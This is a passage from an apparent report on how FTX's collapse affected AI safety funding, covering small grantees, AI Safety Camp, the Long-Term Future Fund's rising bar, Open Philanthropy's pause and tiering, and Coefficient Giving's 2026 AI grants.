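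Some donors also had objections unrelated to FTX. One critic, Mikhail Samin, argued that LessWrong could run for much less than Lightcone spends, and another commenter suggested halving staff salaries. Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, thought LessWrong had done a lot of good and that readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options for giving. But he suspected that the returns on extra funding diminished faster there than at many other groups he funded. His team had not yet decided whether to keep supporting Lightcone when Good Ventures made the decision instead.

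Reputation still affects Lightcone's prospects, including within effective altruism. A 2025 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund helped it make the postponed interest payment, but Habryka doubts the fund will give it another grant. The fund is becoming part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he expects its new leaders to be much warier of any association with Lightcone.

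## Individual researchers, training programmes and the Long-Term Future Fund

AI Safety Support, which had a $200,000 grant from the Future Fund, closed in July 2023. AI Safety Camp, which had $290,000, kept going because its organisers worked without pay. Both groups and many individual researchers had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which in 2023 could not afford everything it wanted to support.

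### Researchers on short grants

The Future Fund's smallest AI grants mostly paid one person for a few months. One researcher received $50,000 for six months' work on AI safety. An undergraduate studying the safety of language models received $46,000 for salary, computing and a scholarship. A six-month grant that began in July 2022 would have run out in January 2023, two months after the Future Fund closed.

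An organisation that loses a donor can postpone a hire or draw on its reserves. Someone living on a stipend usually has only personal savings, and a first-time researcher has no other funder who already knows their work. Many of these researchers had also come to the Future Fund through a regrantor and had little contact with its staff. After November, the regrantor could still write a reference but had no budget left.

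PYMNTS (2023) reported that Korbinian Kettnaker dropped out of his PhD at the University of Cambridge when his FTX funding fell through. Most people in his position would be harder to trace, because news outlets rarely report that someone has taken an ordinary job.

The ML Safety Scholars Program was less exposed, although its award of up to $490,000 was larger. Its summer course had probably finished before FTX failed, so it mainly lost the obvious funder for a second summer.

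Little public information exists about emergency help for grantees who lost FTX funding. Open Philanthropy considered requests to replace FTX's money and turned down at least two groups that train or recruit people for AI safety. There seems to be no public count of how many individuals received emergency help from it or anyone else.

### AI Safety Camp freezes its money

One of the two groups was AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small teams that spend about three months on a research project, mostly online and part-time. Its first eight editions had 251 participants.

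After the collapse, AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate demanded it back. It applied to Open Philanthropy in early 2023 and was refused. That June it had to freeze a year's salary for its three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the other two organisers ran the ninth edition, in 2024, as volunteers. They had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

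A minimal tenth edition would have cost $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two organisers for four months. The frozen money could have covered four such editions, but spending it would have been risky because the camp had nothing else to repay it with.

AI Safety Camp's organisers asked the public for donations in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. By then, one donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000 through the donation site Manifund, which would return their money unless the camp raised another $21,000. The camp eventually raised just enough for a budget edition.

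These troubles also had causes other than FTX. One organiser believed that nobody can make highly capable AI safe, and he ran a stream of projects aimed at stopping its development. He had also criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies. The person who assessed the camp for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund told the organisers that he was not very interested in most of their projects. A commenter under the appeal estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for saying no.

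Former participants disagreed. One thought the camp had less impact than MATS, a full-time mentoring programme for alignment researchers, but guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper. The €5,000 donor, also a former participant, said he might never have become an AI safety researcher without the camp. His project there led to work at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and both of Apollo's co-founders had attended the camp. These are some of the camp's most successful alumni, and it is hard to know how many would have entered the field anyway.

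By 2025 AI Safety Camp was asking donors for as little as $15,000, which would let two organisers support ten projects without running a full edition. It said $40,000 would pay for an edition with 25 projects, and $300,000 would also cover stipends. It counted on only about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, so the frozen $255,000 was evidently not available. It is unclear whether the camp had returned that money, spent it or still held it.

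The Survival and Flourishing Fund then recommended $200,000 for the camp in its 2025 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*. A matching pledge made up $110,000 of this, so the camp may have needed other donors to collect the full amount.

### AI Safety Support runs out while waiting

The money for the camp went through Ashgro, a charity connected with the end of AI Safety Support. AI Safety Support had offered coaching, a newsletter, an online chat group and administrative help to people entering the field, especially those who had no friends in it. JJ, who ran AI Safety Support, later moved to Ashgro.

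AI Safety Support did not rely entirely on FTX. According to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, by July 2022 it had received $200,000 each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund, and $25,000 from EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund.

JJ said in the discussion under *Shutting down AI Safety Support* that the group had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. JJ was also burnt out and no longer wanted to run the group, even with full funding.

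A few days after announcing the closure, JJ learned that the fund had delayed its decision because it was short of money. The fund would already have rejected an application below its normal standard, so the long silence was, if anything, a good sign. A private donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, assuming that the fund had plenty of money and taking the delay to mean it had doubts about AI Safety Support.

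A two-line email about the shortage might have persuaded that donor. It would not have ended JJ's exhaustion, though months of uncertainty probably caused much of it. JJ later wrote that the experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to close.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund decides

The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications from anyone. Its managers generally work part-time and have other jobs, often in AI safety. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone was one of the fund's managers in 2023.

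One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund takes charge of each application, weighs its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above its funding bar, which was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August 2023.

Suppose three managers score a proposal 3.5, 2.5 and 2.4, for an average of 2.8. The fund would have accepted the proposal in June 2023 but rejected it in August with the same scores.

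The scores are less precise than their decimals imply. Managers mainly try to judge whether a grant clears the bar, and they score applications less carefully when these are obviously above or below it. Caleb Parikh, who runs EA Funds, guessed that managers explicitly estimate cost-effectiveness for only 5% to 20% of grants. When the bar rose, they therefore had to distinguish carefully among proposals they could previously have approved with little scrutiny.

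### More applications, then less money

The fund was growing quickly before FTX failed, and applications kept rising afterwards.

| Period | Applications a month | Spending a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 18 | about $0.1M |
| Second half of 2021 | 35 | not given |
| 2022 | 69 | $0.8M to $1M |
| Early 2023 | 90 | about $1M (March to May) |

The range for 2022 is wide because the Long-Term Future Fund's own figures differ. Fund manager Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch, gave a figure of $12 million for the year in a fundraising post (Linch, 2023). Elsewhere, the fund reported about 250 grants worth roughly $10 million.

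According to its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund had paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants since January 2022. It had accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50% excluding those it rejected at first glance. There is no separate acceptance rate for the months after the collapse, but the fund estimated that its first increase in the funding bar, to 2.5, would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022.

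As a rough estimate, if the fund had accepted 37 of every 100 applications at the old bar, it would have accepted about 27 at the new one. In the summer of 2023 it also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar, which would have left about 16 to fund immediately.

The fund did not cut its spending straight after FTX failed. It was still paying out about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, but by 3 July it had less than $1 million in reserve. Some small grantees therefore faced the shortage eight months after the collapse.

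### The $450,000 gap

The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to keep spending $1 million a month. By 13 September 2023 it had raised about $1.1 million from donors, and Open Philanthropy had agreed to add $2 for every $1 they gave. The total of $3.3 million would cover $550,000 a month for six months, $450,000 a month less than the fund wanted to spend. By then Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money, though he said it could still use more.

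This was an improvement on August, when *EA Funds organisational update* projected that donations would leave the fund $640,000 a month short.

Linch thought FTX's failure was a large part of why donations were low, because other longtermist organisations were also short of funds and were asking the same donors for money. Falling technology shares and cryptocurrency prices had probably hurt as well. One reader, using the name sapphire, would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 immediately but feared that AI safety funding might be speeding up AI development. That gift would have covered most of a month's gap even before matching.

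The shortage was severe enough that Parikh valued $100 in August about as highly as $140 in November. A commenter doubted this and asked why the fund didn't make three-month grants and top them up once more money arrived. Linch replied that people on three-month grants might spend much of that time looking for other jobs. Linch added that project leaders would struggle to hire, and that it might not be possible to pay for only part of a student's term.

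By 21 December donors had given at least the $1.75 million needed to receive Open Philanthropy's full match of $3.5 million. Together the two sums come to $875,000 a month over six months, so the gap had shrunk to about $125,000 a month. Some of the money, however, came too late to help people who had applied in the summer.

### Leaving Open Philanthropy

The match was part of a deliberate separation between the fund and Open Philanthropy, which had provided 40% to 45% of the fund's money in 2022. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy, and her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the UK charity that housed EA Funds.

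After the Future Fund closed, both sides wanted a visibly independent grantmaker more than before. Small projects would depend less on one funder, and people might feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Each side would also be less likely to suffer from the other's mistakes, a risk that was easy to imagine after FTX. Bergal agreed to step down, and Parikh began reporting to a board member who did not work at Open Philanthropy.

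Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with the six-month match. Under the old arrangement, if a donor gave the fund $100, Open Philanthropy might have given $100 less, so the donor would unknowingly have been paying for its other projects. With the match, the same $100 brought in another $200. Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from very large donors, because it didn't want the fund to replace one dominant backer with another.

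The Long-Term Future Fund lost its guaranteed income while applications were at a record level and most other donors had less to give. Ville and Jona, who reviewed the funding landscape later in 2023, attributed part of the gap to the new arrangement with Open Philanthropy. So the fund might still have faced a shortage that summer if FTX had survived, though probably a smaller one. According to informal notes by Austin and others, Open Philanthropy stopped funding it from 2024.

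### What fell below the bar

In August 2023 the fund published invented examples of the grants it could make at different levels of fundraising. Parikh and Linch based them on real applications drawn at random from each level, which they altered and blended to protect the applicants.

| Raised over six months | Corresponding bar | Examples the fund could add |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500); a year for a machine learning PhD to study how language models work inside ($120,000) |
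| $5M | 2.5, used from November 2022 to July 2023 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series ($15,000) |
| $7.5M | 2.0, used before November 2022 | A year of theoretical AI research for someone whose earlier grant had produced little ($85,000); people to judge the results of language model experiments ($11,000) |
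| $10M | Lower than the fund had ever used | A master's degree in conflict and security with a focus on AI ($75,000); a conference trip to present an alignment paper ($2,000) |

The August bar of 2.9 fell within the $5 million row, so the master's graduate might have been above or below it. A year earlier, the graduate would very probably have received the money.

Linch also described a typical borderline applicant as someone who was finishing or had just finished a degree at a leading university, had some involvement in effective altruism and above-average ability, and wanted six to twelve months' pay for research that a mentor liked but the fund's managers didn't. He thought the median application of this kind would have passed just before November 2022 and failed just after it. The Future Fund's regrantors had backed many people at a similar stage, so these applicants lost one funder just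 as the Long-Term Future Fund became stricter.

The cuts also affected experienced people. In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund listed some of the most promising projects it had recently turned down, including a $25,000 request from a former machine learning engineer who was studying alignment in a language model that plays chess. The fund's later post, *The grant decision boundary*, listed a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception among its close decisions.

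Growing demand accounts for some of this. With the applications it was receiving in 2023, the fund would have needed $7.5 million every six months to keep its old bar of 2.0. It had never spent that much in six months, partly because it hadn't received enough good applications. Even if its income had stayed at $1 million a month, it would have had to reject some projects that it would previously have accepted.

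### Were training grants cut more?

The fund's published totals don't show whether training lost more than research, because they combine ten months before the collapse with nearly six after it. In 2023 Parikh did not have a good breakdown of spending even by cause, let alone one that separated training from research.

The August examples suggest that training grants were more likely to fall below a rising bar, but 20 blended examples are too few to be confident. None of the three that the fund would have supported with only $100,000 to spend was for training, study or a change of career, compared with four of the nine at the $1 million and $5 million levels and five of the eight at the two lowest-ranked levels. The cheapest grant that would still have been funded at the $1 million level was the physics student's, which was for retraining.

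The fund also had a practical reason to be stricter about training, because it might not be able to support the people already trained. In June 2022 it gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, as MATS was then called, to pair newcomers with experienced researchers. A year later, many participants were asking the fund for money to continue the research they had started. Habryka considered their applications unusually good and urgent, and feared that many would go unfunded.

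It is often hard to tell whether an individual wanted money for training or for research, as with the Future Fund's small grants. The higher bar seems to have mainly hurt people without a track record, whether their project was labelled training or research.

### The fund in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund still exists but is less active than it was in 2022, when it gave $10 million or more. It has usually given around $6 million a year, and its most recent grant update covers the first quarter of 2024.

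In April 2026 the fund said it was in transition and hiring new leadership, so applicants may face delays. Its part-time staff add up to about one full-time person. If applications were still arriving at the 2023 rate of roughly 1,000 a year, staff would have about two hours for each.

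## Open Philanthropy: the pause, the higher bar and later priorities

Open Philanthropy stopped making most new longtermist grants for about seven weeks after FTX failed. When it resumed, it used a standard that would have ruled out roughly 45% of the money it had given over the previous 18 months. It still expected to spend at least as much as before. In August 2026 alone, it committed slightly more to AI safety than in all of 2025.

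### What the pause covered

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced the pause on 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's team resigned. It applied to new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and "effective altruism community growth", the programme behind much of its capacity-building. Open Philanthropy had no investments in FTX and planned no immediate change to its work on global health. But people who had relied on FTX would now come to it for money, and it didn't know how many it could fund.

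At that point, staff had general guidance rather than a numerical funding bar. The guidance covered which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. Karnofsky wanted to rewrite it before making new promises, and he expected the rewrite to take about a month.

During the pause, Open Philanthropy would keep its existing commitments and fund core grantees if a delay would badly disrupt their work. Staff could also approve urgent requests, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear any new bar. Open Philanthropy kept its calls for applications open, but staff mostly stopped assessing submissions.

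These exceptions favoured organisations that Open Philanthropy already knew. An established group might count as a core grantee, but a first-time researcher found by a Future Fund regrantor needed a proposal that looked both urgent and obviously good. The exceptions may explain how the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center received grants that November. FAR AI, another research group, received $625,000 in December, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*. It later grew quickly, and its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025.

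### The call for affected grantees

Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or longtermist community-building. They could apply if FTX had not paid them everything it had promised, if they wanted to set its money aside for creditors, or if the collapse had hurt them in some other way. Staff confirmed that organisations could apply if they were afraid to pay salaries with money the estate might reclaim.

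The form was short. One applicant said the instructions were to write nothing new and attach what they had sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply by the applicant's own deadline, or within six weeks if the request wasn't urgent, but warned that borderline cases could take longer while it settled the new bar.

Applicants had to meet the same standard as everyone else, although Open Philanthropy said it would consider the benefits of stability. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of the applicants.

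Other donors could take part if they had at least a six-figure sum to give. Stern, of Open Philanthropy, said they could either pay into the programme or ask to see particular kinds of application. He acknowledged that paying in would, in effect, replace some of Open Philanthropy's own money. A donor who wanted to fund a project that Open Philanthropy would reject therefore had more reason to ask for the applications.

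One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy promise to cover any clawbacks. If the estate pursued few grantees, this would cost little and spare many people worry. Another reader pointed out that the promise could attract lawsuits, because the estate would have more reason to sue a penniless researcher if a rich foundation had agreed to pay. Open Philanthropy said it didn't expect to offer such a guarantee.

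Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published how many people applied or how much they received in total, though a reader asked about the grants five months later. Its grant pages give some of the amounts. It gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, a figure it last updated in March 2024. It also gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how well neural networks generalise to examples outside their training data.

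These two amounts total $1.1 million, but the programme's total must be higher, because Open Philanthropy lists many of its other recipients, such as organisations, on separate pages. The career grants probably reached only a small share of the individuals who had lost a funder. At $25,000 each, they would have supported about 30 people, whereas the Future Fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000 by June 2022. But many of those projects had finished before November, and some people will have found other work without applying.

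### Ranking 18 months of grants

The pause ended around the turn of the year. A month later, Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how Open Philanthropy had set its new bar.

The head of each team ranked its grants from the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team heads. The combined list covered nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the period and some by funders linked to FTX. They ranked one grant above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. The rankings were based partly on rough estimates of impact and partly on intuition.

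Open Philanthropy sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately. For example, if a training programme had received $2 million, the first $1 million might have paid for its best teachers and the second for a much larger class of weaker applicants. The first half would then rank higher, and the programme could keep that half under a stricter bar.

Karnofsky then divided the list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and worked out how much Open Philanthropy would spend if it funded everything down to each tier. He and his colleagues agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate and the recipient understood that support might stop later.

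Karnofsky gave the results as shares of past spending. In a comment on the announcement, Haydn Belfield counted 142 public longtermist grants from Open Philanthropy since July 2021, worth about $235 million. Applying the shares to his total gives rough dollar amounts.

| Place in the ranking | Share of past dollars | Approximate amount | Under the new bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 or better | 40% | $94M | Fund |
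| Tier 5 | 30% | $70M | Fund under conditions |
| Below tier 5 | 30% | $70M | Reject |

Between 40% and 70% of the old spending would have met the higher bar, and Karnofsky's best estimate was 55%. He stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants, since they had met the bar in place at the time.

We can't tell from these shares how many organisations fell below the bar. By Belfield's count, the ten largest grants came to $129 million, more than half of the total. One of them, $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, made up about 17% of the total, so its ranking alone could have raised or lowered the 55% figure substantially.

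Karnofsky also didn't break the results down by research and capacity-building, or by individuals and organisations, though one reader asked about the latter. Benjamin Todd asked whether the weakest acceptable grant now had to do two or three times as much good as before. Karnofsky had no good answer; Open Philanthropy had ranked its grants because it found their value so hard to quantify.

Several people asked to see the tiers. The commenter weeatquince, who knew the work of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, said that would-be founders hesitated to start longtermist projects because they couldn't tell what Open Philanthropy would fund. Seeing the tiers would also let other donors look for good projects that Open Philanthropy had rejected. Aleks_K replied that readers would treat a judgment on one grant as a verdict on the whole organisation.

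Peter Wildeford and Oliver Habryka were happy for Open Philanthropy to publish their own organisations' tiers. Jonas Vollmer at first offered to let it publish the Atlas Fellowship's tier too, but changed his mind because he expected people to misread the results. According to Wildeford, Open Philanthropy hadn't even told grantees their own tiers. An organisation making its 2023 budget therefore had to guess whether it was safely in tier 3 or could lose its funder after one more revision.

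### How much a funder can spend each year

The choice of tier 4 depended on how much Open Philanthropy could afford, so Karnofsky estimated the fixed amount it could spend each year if it wanted to use up its capital over 20 to 50 years.

If the capital earns a real return of *r* a year and has to last *n* years, the amount available each year, as a share of the starting capital, is

*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

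With a 5% return and 20 years, this is 0.05 / (1 − 0.377), or 8.0%. A fund that starts with $100 million can spend about $8 million at the end of each year. In the first year it earns $5 million and spends $8 million, which leaves $97 million. Its earnings then shrink slightly every year, and the last payment uses up what is left.

| Years the money must last | Yearly spending, as a share of starting capital |
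|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% |
| 10 | 13.0% |
| 20 | 8.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% |
| For ever | 5.0% |

Karnofsky thought the difference between 20 and 50 years was not huge. The shorter period allows 46% more spending a year, which would matter a great deal to grantees near the bar, but that is small compared with the uncertainty about everything else in the exercise.

His other, more cautious assumption was that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of all Open Philanthropy's money, compared with about 30% until then. With the new bar, spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate. That implies Open Philanthropy was planning to spend about 4% of its longtermist capital a year, less than the capital would earn at a 5% return.

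Some readers thought this was far too slow. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked why Open Philanthropy didn't consider spending its AI money over five to ten years, since many forecasters expected very powerful AI within that time. Robi Rahman agreed that it made little sense to stretch alignment funding over 50 years if such systems would arrive within 20. A five-year plan would have allowed nearly three times the yearly spending of a 20-year plan, and probably a much lower bar.

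Karnofsky replied that money might be most useful just before powerful AI arrived, when it would be clearer what to spend it on. Even a 10% to 25% chance of a longer wait gave some reason to hold money back. He also said he had looked down the ranked list and did not think the projects below the bar were good enough to justify spending faster. Outsiders couldn't check that judgment without seeing the list, but it was the stronger part of his answer, because the case for waiting depends on how today's projects compare with later ones.

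### Why spending could rise with the bar

Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or grow despite the higher bar, because many more good projects now lacked a funder. FTX's former grantees were looking for new funding, and the field was expanding.

Belfield's total is about $157 million a year. If 55% of that cleared the new bar, Open Philanthropy would still have had about $86 million a year of acceptable grants of the kind it already made. Berger (2024) estimated in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the set of fundable projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. At that rate, $86 million would grow to $129 million after one year and $194 million after two, passing $157 million after about 18 months. Adding grants to former FTX grantees would bring the total back to that level sooner.

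Alexander Berger had become sole chief executive by then, after Karnofsky left to work directly on AI safety. He also gave the Future Fund's collapse as a reason for moving money towards work on catastrophic risks. Where Open Philanthropy lacks good data, it assumes that returns are logarithmic, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. If a field's expected funding falls from $20 billion to $10 billion, the next dollar does twice as much good. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and Berger thought its collapse had more than halved future funding for that work.

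The fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets supported the same conclusion, though less obviously. Open Philanthropy believed that its global health grants were all of similar value and close to the bar, so a small rise in the bar would exclude many of them. It thought grants on AI and pandemics varied more, and that the best would survive a much larger rise. But the January exercise had excluded 45% of past longtermist dollars, a large share if so many of those grants were far above the bar. Either the bar had risen steeply or many longtermist grants had also been close to it.

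Open Philanthropy decided to keep the higher bar and roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough good projects. In 2023 it mainly hired staff, and Berger reported that spending on these risks hadn't increased much yet.

### Should it have rescued the Future Fund's projects?

Some people had wanted Open Philanthropy to spend much more for a year or so instead of raising its bar. Under the announcement of the pause, one commenter suggested asking the Future Fund's old team which of its grants they were most enthusiastic about and funding those. Only the money had gone, and the people, ideas and earlier assessments were as good as they had been in October. Open Philanthropy would have been covering a loss that it hadn't caused but that nobody else could afford to cover.

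A further argument was that a funder that expects to lower its bar in two years should lower it somewhat now, because otherwise it may let a project close and later pay to start a similar one. Another commenter thought effective altruism might soon attract or produce new billionaires, in which case it could keep spending at the 2022 rate until they arrived. But the commenter who wanted to consult the old team accepted that such a large and unexpected loss had to raise the bar somewhat.

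Opponents replied that a grant from the Future Fund didn't prove that a project met Open Philanthropy's standard. They argued that if a fifth of the FTX-funded projects weren't worth supporting, those projects should close. They added that share prices were low and a recession seemed likely, so a rescued project might still have no other donor after a year or more. One opponent proposed about three months of funding so that people could make other plans. Open Philanthropy's grants for career changes were similar to this proposal.

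The opponents were probably right that standards had been low during the FTX boom. Berger later wrote that FTX's huge commitments had made money look abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's bar for grants. His example was Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford that Effective Ventures had bought with a grant from Open Philanthropy. He said the grant would not have cleared the bar after the collapse, and Open Philanthropy eventually asked Effective Ventures to sell the building.

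The Future Fund had not scrutinized all its projects equally. Several people had reviewed most of the open-call grants, and Beckstead said that Open Philanthropy's own staff had given the fund a lot of help. Open Philanthropy could reasonably have trusted those decisions. It had less reason to trust small regrants, which Future Fund staff had checked mainly for possible harm, although the recipients had the fewest other sources of funding.

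A full rescue would also have been expensive. The Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million by September 2022, about what Open Philanthropy's longtermist programmes had been giving each year. Some of this had already reached grantees, but replacing even half would have taken a large part of a year's budget. Covering the most urgent cases for three to six months would have cost much less and given people time to learn what the new bar was.

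### Share prices, growth and ChatGPT

Open Philanthropy had started cutting back before anyone knew that FTX was in trouble. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it changed its plans in mid-2022 because a falling stock market had reduced its assets. It had tentatively set aside $500 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, but gave $350 million. By the end of the year, its assets had lost almost half their value.

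Much of this decline came from Dustin Moskovitz's large shareholding in Meta, which owns Facebook. Such a fall can severely disrupt a spending plan. Suppose a fund has $100 million and spends $8 million a year, which it could sustain for 20 years at a 5% return. If its investments then fall by half and it keeps spending $8 million a year, the money will run out in less than eight years.

| Cause | When it began | Effect on the bar | Effect on spending to reduce AI risk |
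|---|---|---|---|
| Falling share prices | By mid-2022 | Raised it | Downward |
| Growth of the field | Before 2022 | Raised it | Upward |
| FTX's collapse | November 2022 | Raised it | Upward, as FTX's grantees needed a new funder |
| ChatGPT and later models | From 30 November 2022 | Unclear | Upward, mostly from 2025 |

FTX's collapse best explains why Open Philanthropy paused when it did. Open Philanthropy's assets had been falling for months and the field had been growing for years without causing a pause, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly three weeks after the pause began. It is harder to tell how much the collapse raised the bar for grants, because Karnofsky also cited the falling assets and the field's growth and did not say how much each contributed.

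Part of the rise in the bar may also have reversed an earlier effect of FTX. Open Philanthropy had lowered its bar while it expected FTX to give tens of billions of dollars, a forecast that Berger later called very wrong. Some projects that lost support in 2023 might never have received it without FTX.

Share prices partly recovered, and by March 2024 Open Philanthropy's assets were about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. By then ChatGPT had led newspapers and parliaments to discuss AI risk. Berger thought this had made useful work easier to do, while other philanthropists still gave little for it. Rapid progress in AI had also led him to expect larger effects from the technology, although some of his colleagues had expected something like it all along.

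Even so, Open Philanthropy was slow to increase its technical research grants. Between 2019 and 2022, its spending on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while the staff handling it only doubled. In a September discussion held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), Habryka thought Open Philanthropy was particularly short of people to assess alignment grants. Berger later blamed the delay on difficulty hiring senior staff and on disappointment with earlier research grants. Neither resulted directly from FTX's collapse, so the collapse can't simply be blamed for the research that went unfunded in 2024.

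### Research and capacity-building, 2021 to 2025

Open Philanthropy's published totals cannot be used for a reliable yearly comparison between AI risk work and capacity-building, because the programmes changed names and boundaries and the totals combine different kinds of work. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gave a running total of more than $450 million over more than 310 grants, with no breakdown by year.

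Belfield's list of the ten largest grants is the most useful evidence for the period before the collapse. Five of them, totalling $86.8 million, went to AI research and policy. The recipients included Redwood Research, a technical group that received $20.1 million in two grants nine months apart.

Only two of the ten grants came under the longtermist community growth programme, and they totalled $16 million. But the biosecurity programme had also paid for a shared office and for another organisation's regranting. Counting these as capacity-building brings its total to $31.3 million, about twice the community-growth total and a little over a third of the amount for AI. Capacity-building may have had a larger share of the other 132 grants, which averaged about $800,000.

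No comparable split is available for 2023. For 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has published one figure for technical research, in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and another for its wider work on AI safety, security and field-building, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | Technical AI safety | Everything else in the AI total | AI total |
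|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46M | $122M | $168M |
| 2025 | $157M | $194M | $351M |

Funding for technical research more than tripled in a year, rising from 27% to 45% of the total, while funding for everything else grew by about 60%. This suggests that Open Philanthropy's growth in 2025 favoured direct hazard work over capacity-building, though capacity-building probably grew too. The "everything else" column is the total minus technical research, so it includes security work and possibly policy research as well as training and outreach. Capacity-building alone therefore received less than the column shows.

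In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical research in 2024 (roughly $50 million, by his estimate). It had just appointed Peter Favaloro to lead the work after failing to find a suitable outsider. It invited proposals on a list of research topics and simplified its approval process, and in 2025 it made more than 200 technical grants.

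Capacity-building had helped make this possible. In 2019, Open Philanthropy first gave $250,000 to the student-run programme that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time on AI safety and security. Many of the researchers who received technical grants in 2025 may have come through programmes like this, although MATS's figure doesn't show how many would have entered the field anyway.

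The totals also measure grant commitments rather than yearly spending. The $350,000 for Maryland is about $117,000 a year, and the $11 million that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 covered five years, or $2.2 million a year. If Open Philanthropy renews several multi-year grants in the same year, its total jumps even when the recipients' budgets stay the same.

Name changes also make it harder to compare funding across years. After 2022, Open Philanthropy replaced the word "longtermist" with "global catastrophic risks", and its community-growth programme became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. In October 2025 it renamed its AI programme Navigating Transformative AI (*AI Program Update*, 2025). The following month Coefficient Giving divided its capacity-building work between that programme and a new fund for catastrophic risks in general, though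 the same team continued to do the same work. Anyone comparing the AI programme in 2024 and 2026 by name would count this transfer as growth.

In its public database, Open Philanthropy leaves out most of the grants it recommends to donors other than Good Ventures. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) could not establish how much Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety in 2025 through unlisted grants.

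### Good Ventures becomes more selective

Meeting Open Philanthropy's bar no longer guaranteed a grant. In 2024 Good Ventures, its main backer, stopped funding some areas, including the community around LessWrong, so Lightcone lost its support.

Berger had hinted at a change that March. He reminded readers that Open Philanthropy only recommended grants, and wrote that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had become more closely involved, so some decisions that staff had recently made alone would now reflect the couple's views. Berger also wanted a little more independence from effective altruism, which he described as a community and brand that Open Philanthropy could not control. Concerns about reputation were more likely to count against a capacity-building grant than a grant for a technical paper, because funding a community's venue or website also supports the community.

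Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, largely because it had started working with many more donors. It directed more than $1 billion across all causes that year, of which over $200 million came from people and foundations other than Good Ventures. These donors can choose which causes to support, so one of them may fund a project that Good Ventures won't.

### AI priorities in 2026

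In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might be busy helping to start new organisations that would need large sums only in 2027 or 2028. But within about six months, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 total. It had committed $352 million in August.

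Coefficient Giving wants to act before very powerful AI arrives, which it thinks could happen within a few years. A team led by Claire Zabel plans specifically for this possibility. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets for computing and salaries, and it has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research has more than $70 million for the next two years. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million towards an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Coefficient Giving still pays for training and outreach, and has started a programme called Project Tailwind to find and support people who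 want to found AI safety organisations.

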